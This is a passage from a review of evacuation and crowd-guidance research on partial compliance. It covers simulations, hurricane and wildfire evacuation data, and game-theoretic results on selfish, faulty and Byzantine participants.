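Without guidance, the median trip took 178 seconds, nearly five times as long as an unhindered walk through the short corridor. When everyone followed the advice, the median was about 100 seconds. It was lowest, about 60 seconds, at compliance rates of 20% to 60% for advice to take the emptiest route and 30% to 75% for rotating advice.

When 30% of people comply with emptiest-route advice, about 70% stay in the short corridor, which is crowded but keeps moving, so most people have a short walk. When everyone complies, people spread evenly over the three corridors, and two thirds of them walk farther than they need to. The median also makes intermediate compliance rates look slightly better than they are, because it reflects a typical person in the short corridor and leaves out the longer walks of the minority who complied.

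Disobedience helped here because the planner was aiming for evenly filled corridors rather than short trips, and people who ignored it happened to correct the mistake. A planner that everyone obeyed could have got the same result by sending 70% of people down the short corridor.

### What watching the crowd adds

The two kinds of advice produced statistically similar median travel times at every compliance rate. Watching the crowd mainly reduced crowding. With emptiest-route advice, the three corridors were about equally dense whenever at least 60% of people complied. Simple counting gives a similar threshold of two-thirds, because people who ignore the advice take the short corridor and fill its even share once they make up a third of the crowd. When they are fewer than that, the planner can place everyone else around them, as it could with selfish drivers on Pigou's roads. With rotating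 advice, densities were equal only at full compliance, because the planner kept sending people into a corridor that was already full.

That also affects whether people will go on complying. Under emptiest-route advice, people who accept a longer walk get more space, while those who refuse risk a jam. Under rotating advice, a person may follow the advice into the short corridor and find it packed. Mayr and Köster suspect this person would ignore the system next time.

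Practical constraints limit how quickly a planner can react. Mayr and Köster chose ten seconds between updates because people would miss or distrust a sign that changed every second. They gave everyone the same advice because families and friends won't split up. Their simulated people obeyed only the first recommendation they saw, whereas a real person might turn around after seeing the sign change.

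### A planner that sees only part of the crowd

Monitoring the wrong part of a crowd can be worse than not monitoring the crowd at all. *Fundamental elements in the development of effective crowd control strategies* (Feliciani, Yanagisawa and Nishinari, 2025) reviews a simulation in which people walk around a two-lane loop. They can change lanes at only two places, where a controller tells them which lane to take. Traffic flows best when both lanes hold the same number of people.

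In the worst version, each controller saw only the people coming towards it and didn't know what the other was doing. One would see a full outer lane and send everyone to the inner lane, then the other would see a full inner lane and send everyone back. The whole crowd snaked around the loop in one lane at a time while the other stayed empty. People moved faster when more of them ignored the instructions, because those who stayed in their lane used the space the others had left. Results were best when the controllers could see the whole loop and coordinated. The choice of control method mattered more than the compliance rate.

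### Out-of-date directions on a cruise ship

A planner can also have full information but send its instructions too late. Ma, Gelenbe and Liu (2024), in *Impact of IoT System Imperfections and Passenger Errors on Cruise Ship Evacuation*, compared this problem with disobedience. They simulated three passenger decks of a real river cruise ship, the *Yangtze Gold 7*, as a network of 346 locations with a single exit. A sign at each location shows passengers where to go next, and a central computer updates the signs as the hazard spreads and the ship tilts. If a damaged ship stays afloat for an hour, and the alarm takes five minutes and boarding the lifeboats takes 25, passengers have half an hour to reach the exit.

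Ma and colleagues introduced two kinds of fault:

- **Stale directions.** With some probability, a sign shows directions that are one step old, based on where the passengers were just before they arrived.
- **Ignored directions.** With some probability, a passenger ignores the sign and goes in a random direction, as someone might who panics or can't read it.

When every sign was one step behind, the average evacuation time across all 346 locations rose by 50%. Having half the signs out of date caused more than half of that delay. When passengers who started in their cabins ignored the signs half the time, their evacuation took almost 40% longer.

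These two figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different starting points and fault rates. But ignored directions had a smaller effect averaged over all starting points than in the cabins, and passengers who started in the restaurant lost less time through disobedience than those who started in the cabins. Ma and colleagues conclude that the system tolerates disobedient passengers better than a slow network.

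This is probably because the planner corrects disobedience along the way. A passenger who takes a wrong turn reaches another sign with directions from there, so the mistake only adds a detour. But an outdated sign misdirects the passengers who obey it, and the next sign may be outdated too. Ma and colleagues suggest storing some of the guidance at points around the ship, so that signs depend less on a distant computer when the network is busy.

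The simulated errors were also fairly harmless, because each passenger chose a random direction independently of the others. Passengers who all rushed for the same staircase would cause more trouble.

### Learning who complies during an evacuation

So far, planners have responded to where people are. A planner could also learn why people refuse to follow the plan and use this to predict what they will do next. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to build such a planner for road evacuations.

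In their model, the probability that a traveler accepts a recommended route depends on five numbers that the planner doesn't know. They set the traveler's general willingness to comply and how strongly it responds to extra travel time, congestion, familiarity with the route, and how well recent recommendations have turned out. Anyone who refuses takes a familiar default route to the same destination. Every 15 minutes the planner goes through the following cycle:

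1. It recommends a split of each group of travelers among the available routes.
2. It observes how many took the recommended routes and how traffic moved.
3. It compares these choices with 3,000 hypotheses about the five numbers and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted them well.
4. It updates its estimate of whether an incident has blocked a road, using alarms that are sometimes wrong.

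The planner can measure compliance only when it recommends a route other than the default. When it recommends the default, it can't distinguish travelers who followed the advice from those who never looked at it. A planner that always does this therefore can't estimate how many travelers would take a detour when one is needed. But a bad detour makes travelers less willing to accept the next one.

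Guo and colleagues tested this on part of the highway network of Eastern Massachusetts. Four groups of about 1,050 travelers each had to reach safety within three hours, and more kept arriving. All four default routes shared one road, and an incident could cut that road to a fifth of its capacity. The table reports total travel time in hours, plus a penalty of 20 hours for each traveler still waiting at the start when time ran out and 5 hours for each one still on the road. The short-sighted planners consider only the travelers who are leaving now.

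| Guidance | Average cost |
|---|---|
| None, everyone takes the default route | 27,020 |
| Travelers split evenly among the routes | 7,981 |
| Short-sighted planner that repeats its first plan | 3,542 |
| Short-sighted planner that updates its estimates | 3,529 |
| Short-sighted planner that knows the true compliance behavior | 3,505 |
| Trained planner that looks ahead and updates its estimates | 3,318 |

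The planner that never updated its first plan achieved 99% of the best planner's improvement over no guidance. Updating reduced the short-sighted planner's remaining cost by less than half a percent, while looking ahead reduced it by about 6%. The comparison with no guidance strongly favors all the planners because Guo and colleagues designed the example so that everyone's habitual route runs into the same bottleneck.

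To measure the value of learning, the paper also tests a version of the planner trained to look ahead without revising its initial beliefs about compliance and road conditions. Updating those beliefs lowered total hours by 2.8% when they were accurate at the start and by 3.3% when they were vague. In every case, the planner that learned came within 13 hours, or 0.4%, of one given the true compliance and road conditions from the start.

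So learning worked, but it helped only a little here, just as it added little to Bang and colleagues' route recommendations. One reason is that simulated travelers who refuse are predictable, because they all follow the same formula and fall back on a known route. Learning should help more when people refuse in ways the planner didn't foresee, but Guo and colleagues kept the travelers' true behavior the same in all their highway tests.

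Other recent work uses reinforcement learning to control signs or barriers. *Coordinating dynamic signage for evacuation guidance* (2025) reports that signs that change direction improved evacuation efficiency by up to about 30% over static ones in simulated fires. *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Crowd Flow Control Using Dynamic Barriers* (2026) trains a program to place crowd barriers, and the program's layouts performed better than the existing one in simulation. Barriers avoid most of the compliance problem because people can't easily walk through them, but they also block anyone with a good reason to go that way.

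Researchers still commonly assume in evacuation simulations that everyone fully obeys the plan. Serrano and colleagues (2026) also assume this, and call it a limitation of their results.

### What real people do

Experiments with people are small, and the researchers usually decide how many participants will comply. In *Experimental and simulation study on the effect of lighted guidance signs*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) had 80 students leave a mock-up of part of a metro station through two exits. At each exit, a staff member watched the crowd and turned on a green light when the exit was clear and a red light when it was blocked. Between 10 and 40 of the students ignored the lights. The signs made the evacuation considerably more efficient, especially when only 10 or 20 students ignored them. When the students wore glasses that simulated smoke, the signs helped less and the width of the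 exits mattered more.

Feliciani and colleagues also describe an experiment with people walking around a real two-lane loop. In some runs, monitors showed how fast each lane was moving, and in others, staff directed people with arrows. Participants either chose freely or had to obey.

| Guidance | Free choice: people per second | Must obey: people per second | Free choice: comfort (1–7) | Must obey: comfort (1–7) |
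|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors show lane speeds | 0.85 | 0.77 | 3.88 | 3.38 |
| Staff give directions | 0.79 | 0.77 | 4.44 | 4.18 |

Making people obey reduced the flow with both staff and monitors, by 9% with the monitors. When everyone has to take the faster lane, they probably all switch together and slow it down, whereas people who choose for themselves switch at different times. The differences are small and come from one course, so they are only suggestive. But participants rated staff more comfortable than monitors even when they had to obey, so people may not prefer to follow the planner that moves them most efficiently.

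The effects are even smaller outside the laboratory. *Visual-Motion-Induced Modulation of Pedestrian Trajectories Using Spatially Distributed Multi-Display Signage* (2026) tested screens with moving patterns in a national science museum. The patterns shifted visitors' average position slightly but consistently in the intended direction. Visitors received no instructions that they could have disobeyed.

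### How many would follow the advice in Munich

Mayr and Köster thought 20% compliance was realistic, but in 2022 they had no data on it. *Designing mobile application messages to impact route choice* (Mayr, Templeton and Köster, 2023) reports a survey of 921 Bayern Munich fans and 444 students and university staff. Participants rated how likely they were to take each of the three routes before and after seeing an app message that recommended the long one. The estimated share on the short route fell from about half to between 25% and 36%, depending on the message. Messages that showed the location of the congestion worked best, which suggests that people comply more readily when they can see the reason.

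The method that converts ratings into route shares overstates how often people take the two other routes. A person who rates the short route 4 out of 5 and the others 3 counts as taking the short route 40% of the time. Someone who rates the short route "very likely" and both others "very unlikely" counts as taking it only 71% of the time. The survey therefore puts about half of all fans on the short route before any message, although the same paper reports that the vast majority of passengers use it.

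*A Holistic Guiding System for Pedestrians* (Mayr and Köster, 2026) uses the survey results in a detailed model of the station. In the model, passengers' phones measure crowding and exchange the data directly with one another, and a controller recommends the long route whenever the short one is more crowded. The model assumes that 40% of passengers use the app and 40% of those take the recommended route, so 16% of the crowd complies. Density on the short route fell from about 1.3 people per square meter to often less than 1, even with other passengers walking the opposite way.

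That 16% is below the earlier model's 19% minimum, but the crowd also started out less dense, at 1.3 people per square meter instead of 2. The 16% also includes people who needed no persuading, because Mayr and Köster count anyone who takes the recommended route as compliant, and 22% of survey participants chose the long route before they saw a message. Based on the survey, the best message moves about 26 of every 100 app users off the short route, or roughly 10% of the whole crowd.

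Nobody has checked any of this at the station. Mayr and Köster report that no automatic system of this kind is in use anywhere in the world. When they earlier tried to estimate how many passengers an app could redirect, in *Estimating Pedestrian Flows Using Route Distributions and Sparse Counting Data* (2024), they warned that people may respond differently in real life than in a survey.

The models also have each person decide independently, so a compliance rate of 30% means that a steady three people in ten comply. People in real crowds copy one another. In the virtual fire in *Analysis of pedestrian wayfinding under herd effect in VR fire evacuation*, about 70% of participants took whichever route all 100 computer-controlled evacuees had taken. If a planner updates every ten seconds, compliance might jump from almost nobody to almost everybody between one recommendation and the next.

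## Do people deviate independently or together? Hurricane and wildfire evacuations

In a real emergency, people follow the same forecasts, hear the same rumors and see their neighbors packing the car, so their choices are linked. The Munich station models leave out this link. Whether people deviate independently or together matters a great deal to a planner, even if the average compliance rate is the same.

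Suppose that 10,000 people each have a 10% chance of deviating from a plan. If they choose independently, their differences mostly cancel out. The share of deviators then has a standard deviation, or typical distance from its average, of

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 10,000) = 0.3 percentage points,

so it will almost always lie between 9% and 11%. Now suppose that any two people's choices have a correlation of 0.1. This is a weak link. Learning that one person has deviated raises the chance that another has from 10% to 19%. But the standard deviation becomes

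√(0.1 × 0.9 × (1/10,000 + 0.1 × 9,999/10,000)) ≈ 9.5 percentage points.

Increasing the population to 10 million lowers the figure to 0.01 points if people choose independently, but leaves it at 9.5 points if their choices are correlated.

One pattern with this correlation is that about 7% of people deviate in nine emergencies out of ten, and 38% in the tenth. A planner who knows only that the average is 10%, and leaves room for 15% to deviate, would almost never run short if people chose independently. Under the correlated pattern, the same plan would have far too little room in one emergency out of ten.

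The damage depends on the plan. On Pigou's roads, a planner who does not react to a share s of selfish drivers loses a share s² of the plan's gain, so this correlation raises the average loss only from 1% to 1.9%. The damage is greater in evacuations, because once a road is full, each extra car lengthens the queue for everyone behind it.

### Leaving in turns

Most emergency services divide the area at risk into zones and give each zone a route and a departure time. Staging departures this way mainly protects the people in most danger. Suppose a highway carries 2,000 cars an hour and three zones have 4,000 cars each. If the coastal zone goes first, its last car is on the highway after two hours, and the other zones finish after four and six. If everyone leaves at once, loading the highway still takes six hours, but the last coastal car may wait the full six.

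Software can work out such schedules for large regions. In *Large-Scale Zone-Based Evacuation Planning*, Hasan and Van Hentenryck (2020) divide the evacuation into five-minute steps and choose a route and departures for each zone so that no road exceeds its capacity. They aim to get as many people as possible to safety before floods cut the roads.

The optimal schedule may release a zone's cars in several bursts, which would confuse residents. *A Constraint Programming Approach for Non-Preemptive Evacuation Scheduling* (Even, Schutt and Van Hentenryck, 2015) required each zone to leave without interruption, and its schedules were almost always within 5% of the best ones that allow interruptions. It also tested a stricter rule that two zones never use the same road at once. Evacuation was much slower under that rule, and the paper advises against it when there is little warning.

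These schedules assume that people leave when told to and only then. But many people leave without being told to, which planners call *shadow evacuation*. Others stay despite orders to leave, and those who do leave often crowd onto the same roads. If 4,000 inland cars leave at the same time as the coastal zone in the example, the last coastal car needs four hours instead of two.

### Hurricane Rita, 2005

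The shadow evacuation in Texas before Hurricane Rita was very large. Officials there ordered 1.8 million people to leave, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Fox News reported that state officials estimated 3 million people fled when only 1.3 million needed to.

The University of Houston's *Most Say They'd Evacuate Again*, a poll of Houston's Harris County and seven neighboring counties, helps to explain the difference. In the poll, 62% of people in the evacuation areas said they had left, but so did 42% of those outside them. Only one in five named an evacuation order as their main reason. If 62% of the 1.8 million people under orders left, they made up about 1.1 million of the 3 million evacuees, and the rest, nearly two thirds, had no order. This is a rough estimate, because the poll covered only part of the state.

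These people had reasons in common. Hurricane Katrina had devastated New Orleans less than a month earlier, and Houston had taken in more than 200,000 of its evacuees (Public Health Watch, 2026). Fuqing Zhang, Rebecca Morss and colleagues (2007) interviewed 120 residents of the Texas coast and attributed the mass departure and traffic jams to Katrina's aftermath combined with uncertain forecasts of Rita's path and strength. In the Houston poll, people who left from outside the evacuation areas feared the storm slightly more than those who left the more vulnerable areas. A planner who expected people without orders to stay home was therefore wrong about hundreds of thousands of them at once.

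Journeys took 18 to 24 hours. About 60 people died in the evacuation, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Texas task force prepares for next hurricane season*. They included 23 residents of an assisted-living facility, whose bus exploded near Dallas. Others died in crashes, or of heat exhaustion and heart attacks after dozens of hours in their cars. *2005 — Sep 22-24, Hurricane Rita*, from US Deadly Events, lists published counts of 60, 90 and 107, compared with seven deaths the National Hurricane Center attributed directly to the storm. Rita came ashore near the Louisiana border and largely spared Houston. A state task force said perhaps thousands of people had given up and gone home, and that a direct hit could have been catastrophic for them.

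Texas then improved its preparations for reversing highway lanes and began regular drills. Before Hurricane Ike in 2008, more than 1.5 million people fled, and their trips averaged six to eight hours, according to The Texas Tribune's *Will Another Traffic Nightmare Precede the Next Big Storm?*. Better planning probably helped, but only about half as many people were on the roads.

*Should i Stay or Should i Go*, a study of Galveston after Hurricane Ike, notes that in most regions 30% to 40% of residents in official evacuation zones stay put. The researchers interviewed pairs of neighbors, one who had left and one who hadn't, and found that the two groups seemed to judge the risk by different wind categories. If many people wait for the same category, a small change in the forecast could change all their decisions at once. Harris County's deputy emergency management coordinator told Public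 Health Watch this year that it would be "impossible to predict" whether people would leave at the time they are told to.

### Hurricane Irma, 2017

In *Constructing Evacuation Evolution Patterns and Decisions Using Mobile Device Location Data*, Darzi, Frias-Martinez and colleagues (2021) used location data from 807,623 smartphone users to study evacuation from Hurricane Irma in Florida. They worked out where each person lived from nighttime locations in August, and counted people as evacuated if their phones were no longer within a mile of home around the time of the storm.

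| Order in force | People in the sample | Share who left | Share of all evacuees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 125,399 | 57.9% | 24% |
| Voluntary | 114,392 | 33.7% | 13% |
| None | 567,832 | 33.0% | 63% |

Mandatory orders had a large effect on whether people left, while voluntary orders had almost none. Even so, three quarters of the people who left were not under a mandatory order. The total number who left was 2.4 times the number under a mandatory order. About 3.5 times as many people left without an order as stayed despite a mandatory one.

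Some people without orders would have been away from home anyway, so the phone data probably overstate the shadow evacuation. But a telephone poll after the storm gave similar results, with 57% obeying mandatory orders and 33% of all Floridians leaving.

Officials issued the orders in stages. According to *A Deep Learning Approach for Network-wide Dynamic Traffic Prediction during Hurricane Evacuation* (2022), the Florida Keys received theirs on September 5, and Miami-Dade and Daytona on September 7, when forecasts still showed the storm hitting the east coast. As the predicted path shifted west, officials also issued orders for places such as Naples and Tampa.

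Evacuees followed these stages only loosely. Darzi and colleagues found that orders issued from September 6 to 8 increased departures the next day, but that most evacuees who received orders on September 9 or 10 had already left. More than a quarter of all evacuees left on September 9, the day before landfall. About 13% had returned home by September 10, perhaps because the forecast had changed. Darzi and colleagues recommend issuing orders at least two days before landfall, which would also give staging more time to work.

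### The Los Angeles fires, January 2025

Wildfires leave far less time to evacuate than hurricanes do. *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* (Jiang, Lovreglio and colleagues, 2026) studies the Palisades and Eaton fires, which both started on January 7, 2025. It compares the number of Facebook users in each 2.4-kilometer-wide square of the area with the average over the 45 days before the fires.

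At the height of the evacuation, the share of people who had left ranged from 0% to 95% across the squares and was generally higher near the fire. Squares with almost no departures were mostly in distant zones that had only a warning. In zones under evacuation orders, the average share who had left peaked at about 60% in the Palisades fire and 40% in the Eaton fire.

If residents had all decided independently and with the same odds, the two peaks would have differed by less than a percentage point, because tens of thousands of people lived in each area. They actually differed by 20 points. A correlation of only 0.04 between any two residents' choices is enough to produce typical swings of ten points around an average of 50%. Facebook adds random noise to its figures and blends neighboring squares to protect privacy, but that probably explains little of such a large gap.

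Part of the difference came from the timing of the evacuation orders. The Eaton fire started at 6:18 p.m. At 8 p.m., officials ordered the east of Altadena to evacuate, but they didn't order the west to leave until 3:25 a.m. Departures from West Altadena rose only after that and peaked during the day. All 17 people killed by the fire died west of Lake Avenue, which divides the town, and 15 of them were in the area that received its first order at 3:25 a.m.

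So the planner had caused a whole neighborhood to stay for the same reason. Jiang and colleagues also identified 11 squares where damage was heavy but few people had left. These squares tended to have more poor, disabled and non-White residents and fewer college graduates than the others. A planner who assumes the same compliance rate everywhere will overestimate compliance in such neighborhoods.

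### Simulations with partial compliance

In simulations of whole cities, defection often looks much less harmful. *Effects of Data Resolution and Human Behavior on Large Scale Evacuation Simulations* (Lu, 2013) modelled the evacuation of Alexandria, Virginia, with 129,215 car trips to 21 shelters near the city limits. The plan sent each driver to the nearest shelter, with a preference for highways. Half of the drivers who did not comply went to their second-nearest shelter and half to their third-nearest.

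Lu ran the simulation with two maps of where people live, one dividing the city into 62 zones and the other into 5,657 cells about 90 meters wide. Each figure in the table is an average over 30 runs.

| Compliance rate | 62 zones: time until 80% are out | 62 zones: out within 7 hours | 5,657 cells: time until 80% are out | 5,657 cells: out within 7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 251 min | 99.3% | 343 min | 89.1% |
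| 70% | 253 min | 98.9% | 353 min | 87.9% |
| 50% | 280 min | 96.2% | 353 min | 88.1% |
| 30% | 301 min | 92.5% | 378 min | 86.2% |
| 0% | 342 min | 86.5% | 402 min | 85.9% |

When 30% of drivers ignored the plan, the evacuation took at most ten minutes longer. Even when nobody complied, it took 36% longer on the coarse map and 17% longer on the detailed one. With full compliance, it took 92 minutes longer on the detailed map than on the coarse one, the same increase as when nobody complied on the coarse map. Lu explains that the coarse map spreads each zone's cars too evenly and so underestimates congestion.

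The simulated defectors were unusually orderly. They all left, none without an order, and they split equally between two other shelters, so the results are weak evidence about an evacuation like Rita's. The plan also sent everyone to the nearest shelter without trying to balance traffic, so defectors had less to disrupt.

Noncompliance can affect phone networks as well as roads. Barrett, Channakeshava and colleagues (2012), in *Human Initiated Cascading Failures in Societal Infrastructures*, simulated a chemical release in downtown Portland, Oregon, that required about 174,500 people to leave. More phone base stations were overloaded at 70% compliance than at 90%, because the larger number of people who did not comply spread calls over more stations. At 90%, traffic jams concentrated callers around a few stations. Planners who rely on phones to reach people would need to allow for this.

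### Routes that never fork

Planners can also reduce the number of decisions evacuees make. A driver who has a 95% chance of taking the correct branch at each of five forks completes the planned route only 77% of the time.

In a *convergent* plan, routes may merge but never split. Everyone who reaches a junction continues along the same road, so the routes form a tree, with homes at the tips of the branches and a safe place at the root. Officials can then close the other roads. According to Even and colleagues, this ensures compliance and avoids the congestion that starts when drivers slow down at a fork. It works even if many drivers want to turn off at the same place, because the roads they would take are closed.

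Hasan and Van Hentenryck tested such plans on a flood plain northwest of Sydney with 80 zones and 38,343 vehicles. They calculated how long it would take to get everyone out, then ran the plans in a simulator that models each car. They tested the plans with and without reversing lanes to carry more outbound traffic, and with up to three times as many vehicles. The table shows the minutes until the last car is safe.

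| Vehicles | Lanes reversed? | On paper, forks allowed | On paper, no forks | Simulated, forks allowed | Simulated, no forks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present number | No | 260 | 335 | 343 | 399 |
| Present number | Yes | 195 | 225 | 274 | 249 |
| Three times as many | No | 675 | 925 | 998 | 1,148 |
| Three times as many | Yes | 475 | 560 | 830 | 705 |

The plan without forks always has a longer calculated evacuation time because it uses fewer roads. In the simulator, though, traffic streams that split and crossed at junctions got in each other's way, so the plans with forks took 40% to 49% longer than calculated, compared with 20% to 23% for those without. With reversed lanes, the plan without forks was faster at six of the eight population sizes tested. With three times the population and a ten-hour deadline, it got 92.3% of vehicles out, compared with 70.2% for the plan with forks.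 Without reversed lanes, the plan without forks was slower at every size.

All the simulated drivers followed their instructions, so these figures measure the benefit of simpler traffic but not any benefit from better compliance. A plan without forks also can't make people leave, or stop others from leaving early. Everyone on a branch depends on the same road, so a crash or a fallen tree could trap them all. Operators run power grids so that the system can survive the loss of any single line. Hasan and Van Hentenryck suggest applying the same rule to evacuation plans, but leave this to future research.

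### Navigation apps

Navigation apps could make many evacuees change their route at once, but there is little direct evidence of this. Lu cites surveys after several hurricanes in which evacuees said they had changed their route because of live traffic information, or were willing to. Darzi and colleagues recorded when people left and how far they went, and Jiang and colleagues tracked movements between grid squares, but neither study shows whether people were following an app's route.

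Many people turn to the same app in an emergency. *Fuel shortages during hurricanes* cites a report that people downloaded GasBuddy, which shows which gas stations have fuel, 300,000 times in the run-up to Irma, compared with 30,000 on a typical day. The downloads don't show whether the app sent people to the same stations. The closest evidence on routes comes from the simulations of everyday traffic in three cities, in which recommended routes converged on fewer roads as more vehicles followed a navigation service.

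AI assistants that give many people the same advice could have a similar effect. The evidence is even more indirect and comes from teams of language models that tend to agree with one another even when they are wrong.

An evacuation planner can at least make sure that the apps' data include road closures and reversed lanes. If these are missing, as the street sign in Fremont was, every driver who trusts the app will make the same mistake.

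## Are the defectors selfish, faulty or hostile? Results from game theory

Most people who ignored their instructions in the hurricanes and wildfires were trying to keep themselves safe. A planner can often predict what such people will do, and can sometimes pay them to comply. Neither works on someone who makes a mistake or wants the plan to fail, so a plan that no selfish participant would disrupt may still collapse because of one person's mistake.

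*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) describes a group of people bargaining at a table. If they all stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, the leavers get 1 each and those who stay get 0. Nobody gains by leaving, alone or with others, so the plan to stay is in everyone's interest. But if one person leaves anyway, from confusion or spite, everyone who stays gets 0 instead of 2.

### Gains for the deviators and losses for the rest

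Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, separate two kinds of protection that a plan can offer:

- A plan is *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to k participants can deviate together in a way that makes any of them better off.
- A plan is *t-immune* if up to t participants can do anything at all without making those who follow the plan worse off.

A plan is *(k,t)-robust* if no coalition of k players gains by deviating, whatever t others do, and those t players can't hurt the rest. In a bargaining game, the plan for everyone to stay at the table is k-resilient for every k, meaning that no coalition gains by leaving. But it isn't 1-immune, because a single player who leaves can hurt those who stay.

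The user equilibrium in traffic guarantees only that no driver can gain by deviating alone. That can be weak protection even against selfish people, who may gain by deviating together. In another of Halpern's games, everyone picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each gets 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two get 2 and the others get nothing. In every other case, nobody gets anything. When all are picking 0, one person who switches alone loses, but any two who switch together double their payoff.

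Participants with unexpected aims can also be helpful. Abraham and colleagues cite a study of the file-sharing network Gnutella in which almost 70% of users shared no files, while the top 1% of sharing computers supplied nearly half of all responses. Sharing brought legal risk and no obvious reward, so a designer who assumed that everyone was selfish would have predicted that no one would share.

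Their main example is a secret, such as the code to a safe, that a dealer has split into shares. In the strictest version, only all n shares together reveal it. Everyone wants the code, but a player might prefer to be the only one who learns it, by collecting the others' shares and withholding their own. A trusted mediator can prevent this:

1. In each round, the mediator gives every player a fresh share. With probability α the shares encode the real secret, and otherwise they encode a blank.
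2. All players send their shares to one another at the same time. Only then can they tell whether the round was real.
3. If anyone fails to send a share, the others stop for good.

Suppose the code is worth 10 to a player when everyone learns it, 15 when that player alone does, and nothing when nobody does. If half the rounds are real, withholding a share earns 7.5 on average, so it is better to cooperate and earn 10. This holds as long as the proportion of real rounds, α, is at most 2/3, and even a coalition of all players but one can't gain by cheating.

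Yet one hostile player can keep the secret from everyone by staying silent. The threat to stop deters selfish players, but a hostile player wants the others to stop. Abraham and colleagues therefore require fewer shares to reveal the secret, so that the players can do without some and detect false ones.

### Why a third of the group is too many traitors

Computer scientists call a participant *Byzantine* if it may behave in any way, including deceptively. The name comes from a problem that Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described in 1982. In Halpern's version, a general wants to attack or retreat, and some of the soldiers, possibly including the general, are traitors. The loyal soldiers must all reach the same decision, and if the general is loyal, that decision must be the general's.

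If a general and two soldiers can only send one another unsigned messages, and one of the three is a traitor, the loyal two cannot be sure of agreeing on a plan. When soldier A hears "attack" from the general but soldier B reports hearing "retreat", A cannot tell whether the general or B is the traitor.

- If B is lying, A has to attack, because the general is loyal.
- If the general is lying, B really did hear "retreat" and now hears the opposite from A. B is in the same position as A, so if A follows the direct order and attacks, B follows the direct order and retreats.

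A can't tell the two cases apart, so no rule is right in both. More messages don't help, because the traitor can keep up the lie.

A general and three subordinates can cope with one traitor among them. The subordinates tell one another what order they received, and each follows the majority. If one subordinate is the traitor, the two loyal ones each have at least two true copies of the order out of three. If the general is the traitor, all three subordinates have the same three reports and reach the same decision. A group of any size must have more than three times as many members as traitors, so 100 participants can tolerate at most 33.

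If the general signs each order, the limit disappears, because subordinates cannot forge orders and can detect a general who signs contradictory ones. A trusted planner also removes the limit, because the general can tell the planner, who relays the order to everyone else. The limit matters when the group has no center, as in the flat teams of language-model agents, or when the planner may be a traitor.

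Halpern summarizes results on how large a group must be to replace a trusted planner with an exchange of messages that leads to the same outcome. The table applies the formulas to ten colluding selfish participants and to ten Byzantine ones.

| What the group has | Condition on group size n | Smallest group, ten selfish | Smallest group, ten Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages only | n > 3k + 3t | 31 | 31 |
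| Known payoffs and a way to punish deviators | n > 2k + 3t | 21 | 31 |
| Messages that everyone sees | n > 2k + 2t | 21 | 21 |
| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | 11 | 31 |
| Cryptography and a trusted list of public keys | n > k + t | 11 | 11 |

In the last three rows, the group matches the planner only approximately, but the error can be made as small as desired. Punishment reduces the group size needed against selfish participants but does nothing against Byzantine ones. Abraham and colleagues assumed that messages arrive in regular rounds, which real networks don't guarantee.

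### Rules that tolerate unidentified mistakes

With a trusted planner, a group can tolerate more faults. *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) considers a planner who writes the rules of a game for n players to bring about a particular outcome. Up to t players (k in the paper) may do anything, whether because they are confused or because they want the planner to fail. Neither the planner nor the other players know who these players are or how many there are.

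Eliaz's *fault-tolerant equilibrium* is a set of recommended actions, one for each player, such that following the recommendation is best for every non-faulty player i, whatever the faulty ones do:

g(a*ᵢ, a_M, a*_rest) is at least as good for i as g(aᵢ, a_M, a*_rest).

The rule g turns actions into an outcome, the stars mark recommended actions, M is any set of up to t faulty players, and a_M is anything they might do. With t = 0 this is an ordinary equilibrium, and with t = n − 1 each player's recommended action must be best whatever all the others do.

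Good incentives alone do not guarantee the outcome the planner wants. In a second-price auction, honest bidding is in everyone's interest, but one faulty bidder who bids far too much still wins the item, even if the planner wanted it to go to the person who values it most. Eliaz therefore also requires the outcome to remain one the planner intended when any t players depart from the recommendation.

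One of his examples is a prize, such as an apartment, that should go to whoever values it most. The players know who that is, but the planner doesn't. Each player would most like to win. Failing that, they prefer the right person to win, then nobody, then some other undeserving player. With seven players, of whom up to two may be faulty, everyone names a winner:

1. If at least five name the same person, that person wins.
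2. If exactly four name the same person, that person still wins, unless the other three all name someone outside their own group of three. Then that person wins.
3. In most other cases the planner keeps the prize.

Suppose the honest players name the right person. Two faulty players can't change the result, because five honest votes remain. If a selfish player joined them, the three still couldn't give the prize to one of themselves. They could only give it to someone the selfish player thinks undeserving.

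The second rule also breaks up false agreements. If all seven players named the wrong person, a player who suspected that two others were about to name the right one would want to join them, so the agreement wouldn't be a fault-tolerant equilibrium. It would still be an ordinary equilibrium, because if each player were sure that the others would stick to the false name, nobody could gain by speaking up alone. Eliaz argues that such agreements are unlikely to last because each player would have to guess precisely what the others believe about the faulty players.

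Eliaz proves that rules of this kind exist for any goal that meets two conditions, if there are at least three players and t < n/2 − 1. The first, *no veto power*, requires the planner to accept any outcome that at least n − 1 players like best. The second, which he calls *k-monotonicity*, roughly requires that the intended outcome never depend on information that no more than t players could dispute. A goal that follows one person's wishes therefore fails if even one player may be faulty, because that person may be the one who makes the mistake.

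Among 100 players, such rules can tolerate 48 faulty ones, compared with 33 traitors in the Byzantine problem. One reason is that each player makes a single announcement to a trusted planner and so can't tell different players different things. But the scheme depends on the players knowing one another's preferences, which is plausible among neighbors but not among the drivers in a city.

### The price of malice

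*When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) introduced the *price of malice*, which measures how much hostile participants harm selfish ones. It is the selfish participants' total cost in the worst equilibrium with hostile participants, divided by the same total in the worst equilibrium without them. A value of 2 means that hostile participants can double everyone else's total cost.

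Later authors define the price of malice differently. *The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games* (Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan, 2009) reports that Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou used the term in 2007 for the extra cost per unit of hostile traffic, which can be negative. The 2009 paper itself measures a *cost of malice*, which compares the costs of players who cooperate under a plan with their costs if everyone cooperated. This measure comes closest to what a planner wants to know.

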